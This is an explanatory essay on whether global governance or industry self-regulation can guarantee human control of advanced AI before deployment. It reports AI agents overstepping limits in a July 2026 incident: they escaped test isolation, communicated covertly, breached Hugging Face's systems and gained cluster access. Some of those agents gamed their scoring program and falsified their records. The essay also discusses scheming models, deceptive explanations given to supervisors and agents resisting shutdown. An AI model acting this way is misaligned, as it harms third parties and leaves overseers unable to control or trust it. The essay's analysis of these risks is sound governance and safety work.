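# Whether global governance can secure human control over advanced AI before it is deployed

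## The question, its terms and the conditions for a yes

AI governance is the making of public or private rules for developing and using AI. One of its hardest questions is whether a strong global authority, or a regime in which AI companies police themselves, could guarantee that humans fully control advanced AI before anyone uses it. Advanced AI means AI that matches or exceeds the best human experts at most intellectual work, including AI research; superintelligence is the most capable end of this range. Full human control means that humans can always direct, correct and shut down an AI system, even in situations nobody foresaw. Answering yes requires showing that governance can guarantee this control, which is a much higher standard than making some systems somewhat safer, as almost any sensible rule would.

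The models on public sale in December 2026 seem to fall short of advanced AI, but not by much. They work as agents, taking a goal in ordinary language and pursuing it through many steps with software tools. GPT-6 Astra, according to its developer OpenAI, can fill in online forms, analyse scientific data, and build a website and then check that it works. The research group Epoch AI reports in *Our latest work* that it tried six models on real tasks from its own office, and that none met the standard it sets for an employee. OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceXAI lead the field in the United States, and Chinese companies such as DeepSeek build competing models. The pace of progress makes the question urgent. In November 2026 the independent evaluator METR, in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), estimated that Anthropic was improving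 its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that this estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how one analyses the benchmarks. METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current speed-up to help from AI. It found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year, so an agreement that takes several years to negotiate could easily arrive after the systems it was meant to govern.

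### Making and using a frontier model

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given time. It is a neural network, a very large web of simple calculating units in which each connection has a numerical strength, or weight. Its behaviour comes from training, which adjusts these weights, rather than from code that programmers write line by line. During training, a program feeds the network an example, measures how far the output is from the target, and shifts the weights slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. It repeats this over billions or trillions of examples.

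The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), a scientific synthesis that governments initiated in 2023, divides the process of building an AI model into stages. Developers first gather and clean data, much of it from the internet. Pre-training on that data takes weeks or months and tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and it gives the model broad knowledge. Post-training then makes the model usable. Developers train it further on chosen examples, reward the outputs that human raters prefer, and reward correct answers in fields such as mathematics and programming, where a computer can check them. They alternate this training with tests until they are satisfied with the results. Engineers then connect the model to other software, such as a chat window, a web browser, a memory and filters that block harmful requests.

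Deployment means putting the system to use so that it affects the world. It often begins before the public hears of the model, with internal deployment, in which the developer uses the model for its own work, such as writing code or running experiments. Public release comes in two main forms. Most leading developers keep the weights on their own servers and sell access, so they can monitor how people use the model and withdraw it if necessary. Others release open-weight models, publishing the weights so that anyone can run and alter them, and nobody can recall these models once they are released.

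Compute is the computing power that trains and runs these models. The size of a training run is the total number of FLOP it takes, where a FLOP is a single arithmetic operation such as an addition or a multiplication. Chip makers quote speed in FLOP per second. The largest run known to Epoch AI in mid-2026 took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and the compute behind frontier language models had grown roughly fivefold a year since 2020. The usual reference chip is Nvidia's H100, which performs roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second at its best. One H100 would need nearly 16,000 years to complete the largest known run. A cluster of 100,000 would need about two months, and longer in practice, since chips rarely work at full speed.

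Hardware on that scale interests regulators because it is hard to obtain and fairly hard to hide. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, fabricates nearly all leading AI chips, as Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) explains, and one Dutch company, ASML, makes the most complex machines in the production line. There are also few buyers. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives median estimates for the five American developers at the end of 2025, ranging from 615,000 H100-equivalents at SpaceXAI to 1.74 million at OpenAI. Several governments already use a compute threshold, an amount of compute above which a rule forbids, licenses or monitors AI development.

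### Why the developers' intentions may not carry over

Alignment is the degree to which an AI system pursues what its developers or users intend. Training does not automatically produce alignment, because it reinforces whatever behavior scores well, which may not be what the developer intended.

Sometimes the training score is a poor measure of what the developer intends. Bengio and colleagues describe an experiment in which feedback on a model's answers made it better at convincing human evaluators that it was right, but no better at being right. The evaluators wanted correct answers but could reward only answers that looked correct to them. In other cases the score rewards the right thing, but the model still learns the wrong goal. Researchers trained an agent to collect a coin in a video game, and during training the coin always lay in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent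 ignored it and went to the old spot. Fetching the coin and going to that spot had earned the same reward throughout training, so the researchers could not have told from the scores which of the two the agent had learned. The developer of a frontier model has the same problem with a far larger set of situations, most of which it cannot list in advance.

Alignment concerns what a system tends to do when left to itself, whereas control concerns what people can do about it. A badly misaligned system can still be under control if it runs on an isolated machine and a person approves each step. A system might also follow its developers' intentions faithfully but leave nobody able to overrule it once those intentions turned out to be mistaken. The more of a system's work people are unable to check, the more control depends on alignment.

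### From a design problem to a political one

Bengio and colleagues trace this worry to three founders of computing, Alan Turing, I. J. Good and Norbert Wiener, who wrote before any machine could justify it. In 1960 Wiener warned that anyone who gives a machine a purpose should be sure it is the purpose they really want, which anticipates the case of the persuasive wrong answers. In 1965 Good imagined an "ultraintelligent" machine that could design still better machines. He thought it would be the last invention people needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) examined that condition at book length.

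Most of this early writing treated control as a problem of how to design a machine that people could still govern. Governments began to seriously consider who would make every builder do so in 2023, in the months after ChatGPT made the technology famous. That July, *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) sorted the ideas then in circulation into four models. One was a commission to establish scientific consensus, like the UN's climate panel. Another was an organisation to set safety standards and perhaps monitor compliance, with the International Atomic Energy Agency among its precedents. The other two were a public-private partnership to spread access to the technology and a joint safety research project modelled on the physics laboratory CERN.

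They acknowledged that standards might not keep up with the technology, that it was unclear what would induce states to take part, and that adequate monitoring across the major geopolitical divides would be very difficult, though they thought the great powers might share an interest in safety. That November, governments met at Bletchley Park in England and named "issues of control" among the particular risks of frontier AI. The UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, told the meeting that global oversight should rest on the principles of the UN Charter, as UN News reported in *At UK's AI Summit, Guterres says risks outweigh rewards without global oversight* (2023). These efforts concerned much weaker models than today's and did not create a body with the power to compel developers across borders.

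### Two routes and the ground between them

A global authority is any body or binding arrangement able to set and enforce rules on AI developers in all relevant countries. A treaty among a few governments would qualify, even without a new organisation, if it covered every relevant developer. The authority must have the power to inspect data centres, cut off the supply of chips and halt training runs, even if the developer objects. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes that a coalition of states prohibit new training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, monitor those between 10²² and 10²⁴, and restrict research that could undermine the limits. The upper threshold is one five-hundredth of the compute used in the largest run that Epoch AI knew of in mid-2026, so the proposal would forbid building today's frontier models as well as future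 ones.

Self-regulation means rules that AI companies set, monitor and enforce themselves, alone or together, without legal compulsion. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) describes a voluntary accord of this kind. The argument for self-regulation is that the people writing the rules know the models because they built them, and can tighten a test in the week they discover it is too easy. The argument against it is that companies can loosen their rules just as quickly.

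Most real proposals lie between these two extremes. The literature review *Advanced AI Governance* lists safety practices within laboratories, licensing regimes, rules on inputs such as chips, new national institutions, bilateral and multilateral agreements, and temporary or permanent pauses. Many of these mix the two routes. A national licence is compulsory, but only inside one country, and a treaty may leave testing to the companies it covers. The multilateral framework that Guterres called for in November 2026, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026), could fall almost anywhere on this scale, depending on its overseers' powers. The extremes are still worth examining because a mixed scheme has to solve the problems of whichever parts it borrows.

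### Six conditions

For a yes by either route, six things have to be true.

1. Full control is possible. Some method exists, or could exist, by which people can direct, correct and stop a system at least as capable as they are, whatever happens.
2. People can establish that they have it before a defined moment. Control that nobody can demonstrate gives a regulator no grounds for letting a system through.
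3. The rules reach every capable developer, including government programmes, companies that signed nothing, and anyone able to build on an open-weight model.
4. Someone detects breaches.
5. Rivals agree to the rules and enforce them in time.
6. The authority itself stays accountable.

Possibility and proof are mainly technical matters, and the rest of the list is mainly political. The political items also depend on one another. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models an agreement between two rival powers to pause frontier AI. Each must want to join and must pay for monitoring. Either may advance in secret, so the other must have a credible response. The pause is sustainable only while the monitoring needed to deter a secret breakout costs no more than either side gains by cooperating. A response is useful only if it comes before the cheater has caught up with the frozen frontier, so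 if detection comes too late, enforcement fails too, however accurate the detection is.

Accountability is a necessary condition, even though control of all the world's AI by a small, unaccountable clique would arguably count as "human control" in the literal sense. An authority strong enough to stop any AI project on earth can also exempt its own projects, and once it does, the rules no longer reach every capable developer. Self-regulation has the same problem, since the companies that write and enforce the rules profit from the exemptions.

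A guarantee requires all six conditions to hold at once. Suppose, for illustration, that each had a 90% chance of holding. If they were independent, the chance that all six held would be 0.9⁶, or about 53%. They are not independent, and the chance could be anywhere from 40% to 90% depending on how they are related. It can never exceed the chance that the least likely condition holds. The guarantee would fail if the control method did not work, however good the inspectors were, or if a developer declined to use a perfect one.

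A single failure rules out full control, but considerable partial control can remain. If inspectors can find only very large training runs, those runs can still be subject to rules, and tests that catch only the failures somebody thought to look for still catch those failures. At the opposite extreme is what Bengio and colleagues call loss of control, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining it is extremely costly or impossible. How reassuring partial control is depends on what the remaining uncontrolled systems could do. Controlling nine developers in ten removes most of the danger if harm grows with the number of uncontrolled systems, but the tenth developer matters more than the other nine if its system could do irreversible damage alone.

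A ban changes which conditions come first. An authority that forbids advanced AI needs reach, detection, agreement and accountability immediately and for as long as the ban lasts. It does not yet need to know whether full control is possible or how to prove it, so researchers have time to work on those technical conditions. If full control turns out to be impossible even in principle, the ban will have to be permanent.

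## Whether complete human control is possible in principle

Control over a machine comes in degrees. The most basic is the ability to stop it. Correcting it is harder, because the machine has to accept a change to its goals or behaviour and keep working. Directing it means getting it to do what people want, and foreseeing its behaviour means knowing in advance what it will do. People often have some of these without the others. Anyone can unplug a washing machine without understanding it, and a spectator can be sure that a chess program will beat a beginner without being able to predict its next move. Full human control does not strictly require foresight, but a regulator who must approve a system before anyone uses it needs a good deal of foresight.

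AI researchers call a system corrigible if it lets people correct it and shut it down. In *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, Nayebi (2025) restates five requirements that other researchers set out in 2015. The system must shut down when asked, must not stop people from asking, must not try to get itself shut down, must build only successors that also obey shutdown orders, and must otherwise do its job. Nayebi proves that an agent that simply maximises a single reward score cannot meet all five in every environment. In the model, the agent earns nothing after shutdown, tampering with its own reward signal earns more than any honest work, and some outcomes that people consider catastrophic still earn a little, so an agent that maximises its total reward has a reason to avoid being shut down.

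### Four ways to obey an order

Directing a machine can mean several things. Yampolskiy (2020), in *On Controllability of AI*, imagines a passenger who tells a self-driving car to stop. Under explicit control, the car stops at once, even in the middle of a motorway. The passenger has complete authority but no protection against a badly judged order. Under implicit control, the car uses some common sense and waits until it can stop safely, perhaps on the shoulder. This is safer, but the car now decides when to stop.

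Under aligned control, the car guesses that the passenger needs a toilet and drives on to the next rest stop. This is probably what the passenger wanted, but if they had smelled smoke, a car that took them literally would have been better. Under delegated control, the car doesn't wait for an order and drops the passenger at the gym because exercise would do them good. The passenger may well be healthier as a result, but the car decides where they go.

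Yampolskiy concludes that people can either keep control, including the power to give terrible orders, or hand it to a machine that looks after them, but that neither choice gives them both control and safety. This is a serious difficulty, although one system can combine several kinds of control. A car could interpret casual requests according to their likely intent but obey an emergency stop button literally. Its designers would still have to decide which orders it should take literally, and somebody would eventually press the button where stopping is dangerous, such as on a motorway.

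Yampolskiy also offers a proof that full control is impossible, but its scope is narrow. Brcic and Yampolskiy (2021), in *Impossibility Results in AI*, acknowledge that it covers only explicit control, and only under "degenerate conditions" in which orders refer to themselves. One such order is "Disobey this order", which a machine can neither obey nor refuse consistently. They add that the same proof applies to controlling other people and even oneself. Armies can still command soldiers even though no soldier could obey such an order, so the result is of little use to a regulator. The proof also leaves open whether the other three kinds of control are possible.

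The broader thesis does not depend on that proof. Yampolskiy accepts that people can fully control a simple program for playing noughts and crosses, because they can verify its code. The worry is the worst case, a superintelligence that keeps improving itself. Nobody has shown that people could control such a system even in principle, and Yampolskiy argues that people can at best make AI safer, never completely safe.

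But the lack of a proof that control is possible does not show that it is impossible. In a passage Yampolskiy quotes, Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first researchers to work on the problem, points out that a claim of impossibility covers every design anyone will ever think of, so a single working design would refute it. Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, adds that the failure to find a solution so far is only weak evidence that none exists. Proving impossibility would require a theorem about all possible designs, and computer science has some theorems of roughly that kind.

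### The argument from computability

*Superintelligence cannot be contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2016) argues that it is impossible to write a program that can inspect any AI system and block it exactly when it would harm people, even if the program had a perfect definition of harm written in a precise programming language.

The proof about harm relies on the halting problem, which is to work out whether a given program will ever finish on a given input. In the 1930s Alan Turing proved that no program can answer this correctly in every case. Suppose one could. A programmer could then write a second program that runs this predictor on its own code and does the opposite of what is predicted. It would loop for ever if the prediction was that it would finish, and finish if the prediction was that it would loop. The prediction would be wrong either way, so the perfect predictor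 cannot exist.

1. Take any program T and any input I. Write a new program that first runs T on I in isolation, where it can hurt nobody, and then performs some harmful act.
2. The new program does harm only if T finishes. If T runs for ever, the new program never reaches the harmful act.
3. Now suppose that a perfect test for harm exists, and apply it to the new program. A verdict of "harmful" would reveal that T finishes, and "harmless" would reveal that it does not.
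4. The test would therefore solve the halting problem for every T and I. Turing proved that no program can do so, and the perfect test for harm cannot exist either.

To apply this to superintelligence, Alfonseca and colleagues assume that such a system could run any program on input as complex as the state of the world.

The same limit applies to properties other than harm. Rice's theorem, published in 1953, shows that no general test can decide whether programs have a given property of behavior, unless all programs have it or none do. No general test can therefore pick out exactly the programs that obey stop orders, or those that never lie. The theorem does not cover properties of a program's description, such as whether it has at most 100 internal states, an example from *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026). That property can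 be checked by counting, but safety depends on what the program does.

*No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) shows that watching a program can prove it has broken a prohibition, because the forbidden act appears in the record, but no amount of watching can prove that it never will. One example is a program that searches the even numbers above 2 for one that is not the sum of two primes, and performs the forbidden act only if it finds one. The program is safe if and only if Goldbach's conjecture is true, which was still an open problem when the paper appeared in November 2026. It passed every trial run, the longest of which lasted a million steps.

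Duties are harder to check than prohibitions. If a program must eventually answer every request, then in general nobody can confirm either that it complies or that it does not, because a program that has not answered may just be slow. A duty to shut down when asked has the same problem if it has no deadline. If the deadline is ten seconds, an inspector who is still waiting after eleven knows that the system has broken the rule, but there is still no general way to prove that a system will always meet the deadline.

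### Admitting only what someone can prove safe

These theorems rule out a test that always gives a verdict, is always right and works on every program. A regulator does not need the test to work on every program, because it can refuse any system that its developer has not proved safe, even a harmless one. No harmful system would then pass, provided that the proofs are sound and the definition of harm is correct.

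A sound rulebook, meaning one that admits no harmful program, also rejects some harmless ones. The crudest version rejects everything. A more useful one might admit only programs in which every loop has a fixed limit on its repetitions, which would exclude a good deal of ordinary software. Pérez-Acle proves that every sound rulebook rejects some harmless program hardly longer than the rulebook, so writing more rules never completely solves the problem. However, the gatekeeper can do its job without classifying every program if it has a checkable list that includes everything it must admit and nothing it must refuse.

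Simulations on 2.2 million random programs suggest that the troublesome cases are rare unless someone constructs them to defeat the checker. This is more reassuring for ordinary software than for advanced AI, which might be able to construct such a case itself.

Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024), in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, propose building AI only from components with proven properties, combined in ways that preserve the proof. Neural networks suit this approach in one respect, because a single pass through a typical network takes a fixed number of additions and multiplications. It therefore always finishes, and the halting problem does not arise. Someone could in principle check the output for every possible input, but there are far too many inputs for this to be feasible. A language model that reads prompts of 1,000 word fragments from a vocabulary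 of 100,000 has 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ possible inputs, while the largest known training run took fewer than 10²⁷ operations.

Melo and colleagues suggest a less demanding method: attaching a judge program that examines each output and replaces anything unacceptable with a harmless default. The combined system then always satisfies the judge. But it is hard to write a judge that can recognise harm, whether in a thousand lines of code or in advice to a government minister. Agents make the problem harder because they call the model repeatedly in a loop that may never finish, and outputs that look harmless individually may do harm together.

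A cap on the number of steps guarantees that the agent stops. Pérez-Acle shows that a time limit makes every rule checkable, but that for some programs, any reliable checker must do about as much work as running the program for the whole period.

Some designs are meant to limit the chance of failure rather than eliminate it. Nayebi replaces a single reward with five separate scores: deferring to people, keeping the off switch working, telling the truth, avoiding irreversible effects and doing the task. These are weighted so that success at the task can never make up for disobedience. If the scores are exact, an agent making a single decision always waits for human approval, leaves the switch alone and tells the truth. If the scores are slightly wrong, the probability of a violation is at most C × ε, where ε combines the errors in the scores and in the agent's planning, and C depends on the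 gaps between the weights.

The bound on a single decision is only as reliable as the estimate of ε. The error in the scores has to be small in every possible situation, but a developer can measure it only in situations that somebody has tried. Nayebi accepts that the remaining problem is ordinary machine learning, in which the training data must cover enough cases for the scores to stay accurate in new ones. Nayebi also proves that no general method can decide whether an agent that an attacker has altered will ever stop being corrigible, although checks over a fixed period remain feasible. A cryptographic technique could let an outsider verify such a check without seeing private details.

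The results from 2025 and 2026 concern idealised agents and programs with precisely written rules, so none of these theorems certifies a model that companies now sell. A frontier model is a vast set of learned numbers, and nobody has a formula for all the harm it could do through an action such as sending an email.

Alfonseca and colleagues considered and rejected the proposal to admit only provably safe systems. Formal proof works for tightly restricted programs, such as those that schedule trains, but they argue that a machine able to help with epidemics, poverty or climate change could not accept such restrictions. Their objection is mainly about usefulness, since a society could decide to use only narrower machines. It would give up much of what makes advanced AI attractive, and developers who complied would compete with any who did not. A proof also covers only the version of the program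 that was proved safe. Yampolskiy quotes the argument that anyone who obtained a copy could remove the safety features and distribute the result.

### Supervising something more capable

A regulator who could see everything a system did would still have to judge whether its behavior was acceptable, which might be very difficult if the system were far more capable than the regulator. Rost (2026) argues in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* that theories of government all assume that those who govern and those they govern have roughly similar thinking ability.

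Legislators can hold a central bank to account because they can see whether it meets its inflation target, ask economists to assess its reasoning, and replace its leaders. A bank that is weak on one check can be strong on another. For example, a secretive bank may still answer to a legislature. Rost argues that if a superintelligence did the bank's job, all the checks would weaken together, because each depends on the overseers' ability to evaluate the work for themselves.

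Rost tests this idea on a superintelligence with limited constitutional authority over people, which is the reverse of people supervising an AI. Such an authority would have to justify its decisions in terms that citizens can follow, answer for its mistakes, accept correction and shutdown, and leave people able to contest its power. It would also have to keep to problems that lower levels of government cannot handle, and be able to fail without bringing down everything else. Rost treats all six conditions as necessary, and sorts the failures into three types:

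| Type of failure | Conditions affected | What a remedy would require |
|---|---|---|
| Contingent | Answering for mistakes; accepting correction and shutdown | Technical progress |
| Structural, but open to better design | Keeping to a limited role; failing safely | New institutions, such as several AI systems that check one another |
| Structural, and in need of new theory | Justifying decisions; leaving people able to contest them | Political theory that does not yet exist |

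The analysis of shutdown applies most directly to human supervision. A superintelligence that could resist shutdown might accept it willingly, but that would mean somebody had already solved alignment. It might be built so that it could not resist however capable it was, but nobody has demonstrated this at that level of capability. Or it might be too weak to resist, which contradicts the starting assumption. Rost leaves open the possibility that it would reason its way to accepting correction because human trust helps it do its work, but an authority could hardly issue a licence on that basis.

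One objection is that democratic theory requires citizens to understand their rulers' reasons, so a ruler defined as beyond their understanding is bound to fail its standards. Rost replies that existing institutions get mixed results when judged by the same standards, so not everything fails them. This is a fair answer, but it does not show that a superintelligence's reasoning would be incomprehensible. Rost concedes that engineers may be able to remove the obstacle if it is only a lack of tools for reading that reasoning.

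Brcic and Yampolskiy sketch a proof that human supervisors face a related problem. A useful explanation of a system's decision has to be simpler than the full computation behind it, and several simpler explanations will usually fit. The supervisor cannot tell which of them is true without further information. A dishonest system can pick the most innocent-sounding one, and it gets better at this as it learns more about what the supervisor will believe.

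Supervisors could get help from AI they already trust. Rost notes that weaker supervisors can partly oversee stronger models, and Pérez-Acle mentions schemes in which a trusted model reviews an untrusted model's code before it runs. In principle, people could build a chain in which each model checks a slightly more capable one. Yampolskiy quotes the objection that an AI which switches on a more powerful AI faces its own control problem. Every check in the chain would have to work, including those that people could no longer verify themselves.

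Supervisors do not always need to be as capable as the system they supervise. Checking a proof is usually much easier than finding one, so a regulator could require a powerful system to prove its claims and then check the proofs with a simple program. This would make the difference in ability matter much less where people can state exactly what they require, but not for questions such as whether an economic plan is good for the people affected.

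### The case for complete control

Tao (2025) argues in *The Decision Path to Control AI Risks Completely* that people can keep control of an AI system more intelligent than they are, because it is software that runs on chips and electricity they supply. It can act on the physical world only where people have connected digital controls to machinery, so it cannot operate a mechanical switch that has no digital connection.

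The proposal has five pillars: aligning AI with its users' values, making it comply with existing ethics and law, building in ways to intervene and switch it off, limiting its rights and resources, and reducing side effects such as job losses. Six mandates turn the middle three pillars into rules. AI would have to:

- comply with existing ethics, laws and regulations;
- let people intervene when it could cause serious damage or loss of life;
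- use resources only with human authorisation;
- carry a class of identity distinct from that of humans;
- own nothing; and
- neither vote nor hold office.

Some products already give users what Yampolskiy calls implicit control. A passenger in a Waymo robotaxi can press a "Pull Aside" button, and the car stops shortly afterwards instead of immediately.

The plan is most convincing as a way to stop systems, provided that people control every relevant chip, power supply and switch. Tao recognises that a system might get around the switches by persuading one of its many users to act for it or by commanding robots. In response, Tao proposes severe penalties for people who help it, the same mandates for robots, and devices that destroy themselves if anyone tampers with them. Tao also admits that a cloud-based model may be difficult to switch off. With an open-weight model, no single group controls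 all the switches.

A switch also works only if someone uses it in time. Tao cites fatal crashes in which Tesla drivers failed to take over from Autopilot despite repeated reminders. A superintelligence that concealed its intentions would give people even less reason to act.

Directing such a system is harder than stopping it. Tao considers it nearly impossible to align AI with human values in general, and so proposes that it serve its user's preferences within the limits of law and ethics. Developers would then have to make sure that it stayed within those limits, which again requires writing a reliable judge. Tao proposes testing across many scenarios rather than proof. The "complete" control in the title means control "as completely as humanly possible", which leaves room for some human error.

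### Certainty and an acceptable chance of failure

People rarely demand certainty from technology. Alfonseca and colleagues observe that people open phone apps all day with good reason to feel safe, though nobody has proved that doing so will not set off a chain of events that launches nuclear missiles. They doubt that such practical confidence would be justified for a superintelligence. Yampolskiy goes further and argues that partial safety does not exist where human existence is at stake. Tao treats risk management as a matter of acceptable thresholds and the cost of meeting them.

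The most optimistic estimate that Yampolskiy quotes is from the writer Baumann, who put the chance of aligning advanced AI with its operators' goals at about 80%, after allowing for the views of more pessimistic people. The remaining 20% chance of failure would be acceptable in a research project, but not in something people trust with their lives.

The theorems rule out a guarantee of certainty about every possible system, but not a guarantee of a very small chance of failure in systems that a regulator has chosen to admit. The regulator then has to decide what chance is acceptable. Suppose it accepts a 1 in 10,000 chance per year that any one advanced system permanently escapes control. If 100 such systems run for ten years and their failures are independent, the chance of at least one escape is almost 10%. Reducing that to 1 in 1,000 would require an annual risk of about one in a million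 per system, which no realistic amount of testing could confirm directly.

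## The point at which control has to be secured

A regulator that has decided what chance of failure to accept must also decide when developers have to meet that standard. "Before deployment" could mean before a large training run, before the developer uses the model internally, before public release, or before anyone publishes the weights. A later deadline gives the regulator more information about the model but fewer chances to prevent harm.

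| Moment | What a regulator can still prevent | What is already too late |
|---|---|---|
| Before a large training run | The model's existence | Very little, although earlier models and published research remain available |
| Before internal use | The model's work on the company's code, experiments and next models | The weights exist, so someone could steal them, and the model may have done harm during training or testing |
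| Before public release | Use and misuse by the public | Anything the model did inside the company, including its contribution to its successor |
| Before publication of the weights | Copies that nobody can recall | Anything the model did while the developer had the only copy |

Some models do not go through every stage. A research model may never leave the company, and a developer of open-weight models may publish the weights on the day of release.

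Before training, the regulator has no model to test, so it has to predict what the run will produce, usually from the amount of compute. It will sometimes forbid a harmless model or allow a dangerous one. Before public release, the regulator can draw on months of tests and the experience of the developer's staff. If the developer has kept the weights to itself, it can also partly reverse a mistake made at that stage by withdrawing the model, though this can't undo what customers have already done with it.

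*Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) points out that pharmaceutical companies must give the US Food and Drug Administration their trial plans and results before and during testing, when the risks are least well understood. AI rules could impose similar early requirements with only a slightly broader reading of "deployment". *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a report by the safety organisation Apollo Research, found that most of the definitions of deployment it examined could cover more than public or commercial release, and that some explicitly included internal use.

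### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI was measuring how well several of its models could exploit software flaws, partly to decide what safeguards they would need before deployment. It started tens of thousands of agents, and each was supposed to work alone, without internet access.

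The fullest account of what the agents did is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), written with a researcher from Redwood Research after six days at OpenAI. About 1,200 agents found a way to communicate with one another and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files between July 8 and July 13. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Most of the activity came from an internal research model that OpenAI never intended to release, but agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of its commercial models, also took part.

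Nobody told the agents to attack anyone. Many had tasks that turned out to be impossible, and they looked for information that would help them fool the program that scored their work. They believed the program would check how they had obtained their answers, but OpenAI's version did not, so the attack could not have improved their scores. In this case, the problem of training for whatever scores well had effects outside the test.

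The agents often recognised that they were going beyond their task. METR looked at 533 agents that had been in contact with the others for at least four hours when the attack began, and found that over 90% quickly joined in. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) quotes some agents that called the attack unethical and left, and describes a few that tried to stop the others from transferring private data. These refusals didn't prevent the breach, though a regulator could take some comfort from them.

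METR did not assess the damage. According to OpenAI, the agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face servers between July 11 and July 13, obtained a limited amount of private data, and collected credentials, including some for the company's messaging platform. They also copied private test data to a public page. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* adds that they exploited one other outside service. They then turned back to OpenAI's network, where they had administrator access to a research cluster by July 19. OpenAI found no effect on its customers' data or its products.

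Hugging Face noticed the breach before OpenAI, whose agents had caused it. Hugging Face cut the agents off on July 13 and announced the breach on July 16, without knowing who was responsible. The next day OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as an ordinary customer to find out whether the breach had affected its own data, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI's security monitoring raised an alarm on July 19, eight days after the breach began. On July 20 OpenAI connected the alarm to the breach and told Hugging Face, and on July 21 it told the public.

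In late May, about seven weeks before the alarm, an internal team at OpenAI saw agents using the internet without permission and one using the improvised message board. On July 5, after the agents' activity caused an outage, the security team opened an investigation and repaired the affected system, but the people in charge did not realise that agents had been communicating. OpenAI then resumed the tests.

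A rule that applied only before public release would not have covered the main model, since OpenAI had no plans to release it. A rule on internal use would have covered it only if testing counted as use. But then the model would need approval before it could be tested, and the regulator needs test results to decide whether to approve it. Even a rule that covered testing might have applied too late, because agents had begun leaving messages for one another during training, on May 12.

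The safest time to require control is therefore during training, when a developer first lets a model use software tools on a machine with any route to other machines. The developer cannot yet know how the model will behave, so by then it should have isolated the machine and started monitoring the model.

The incident can be seen as ordinary carelessness, because OpenAI had safeguards for its public products that it did not use in these tests. OpenAI later found that, in the same kind of test, adding the instructions and software that surround ChatGPT reduced the rate at which a model compromised the systems around it by a factor of more than 100. It also has monitors that read a model's chain of thought, the reasoning the model writes out as it works. OpenAI estimates that its current monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach, though it had already improved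 them using what it learned from the incident.

These are grounds for optimism about this failure. OpenAI now requires the monitors whenever its stronger models use tools in training or tests. After the most severe alerts, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. But monitoring depends on accurate records, and about 7% of the agents whose records METR examined had falsified parts of them. The examples it found were small trials aimed at the scoring program rather than at people, and the agents did not seem to be trying to disguise their reasoning. A more capable model might falsify its records more thoroughly.

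### Models that help to build their successors

After testing a model, companies usually deploy it internally. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* identifies three ways internal deployment differs from public use: companies configure the model differently, give it privileged access to their systems, and use it for high-stakes work. When a public product goes wrong, customers and journalists notice, and companies often respond by improving it. Outsiders get no such signals from internal use.

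*AI Behind Closed Doors* expects the most advanced AI systems to be used first inside the companies that develop them, and in April 2025 it found that this use appeared to be ungoverned. One of its concerns is scheming, in which an AI system covertly and strategically pursues goals its developers did not intend. Much of the work companies give their models is AI research, so a scheming model could influence the code, data or tests that shape its successor. If a regulator first examined the model just before its public release, it might be too late to prevent that influence.

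Even if a model isn't scheming, using it internally makes the next one arrive sooner. METR estimates that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as before, based on eleven weeks of work at the company between August and October 2026 by the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff. They interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on test scores, compute, staffing and AI use. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores on Anthropic's combined benchmark index have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

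At that pace, a company that used a model internally for three months before releasing it would make progress in that time that used to take almost six months. If a regulator then took three months to examine the model, the company would make as much progress again, unless the rules also restricted internal use during the examination.

The estimate is less certain than its confidence interval suggests. When METR included models from all developers in the calculation, the speed-up fell to 1.4 times. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that Anthropic's models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models. METR also thinks that causes other than AI probably contributed to the acceleration in late 2025, and would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3.

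Where this leads is even less certain. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, calculates that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement, in which AI automates AI research itself, less than a year away. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, take the possibility seriously but see a widening gap between tasks with easily checked answers, on which AI has improved rapidly, and open-ended ones. In their first trial of open-ended AI research, expert reviewers rejected the papers written by AI agents. METR's figure concerns well-specified tasks, so it does not settle the disagreement. But even partial automation of research can let a company build its next model considerably faster, which leaves regulators less time to act.

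Outsiders also have trouble seeing how fast this is happening. METR could publish its main conclusions, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. That worry is reasonable for a company that thinks speed is dangerous, but the redactions leave everyone else dependent on METR's judgement. Embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work inside a company, can see such evidence, while the public and most governments cannot.

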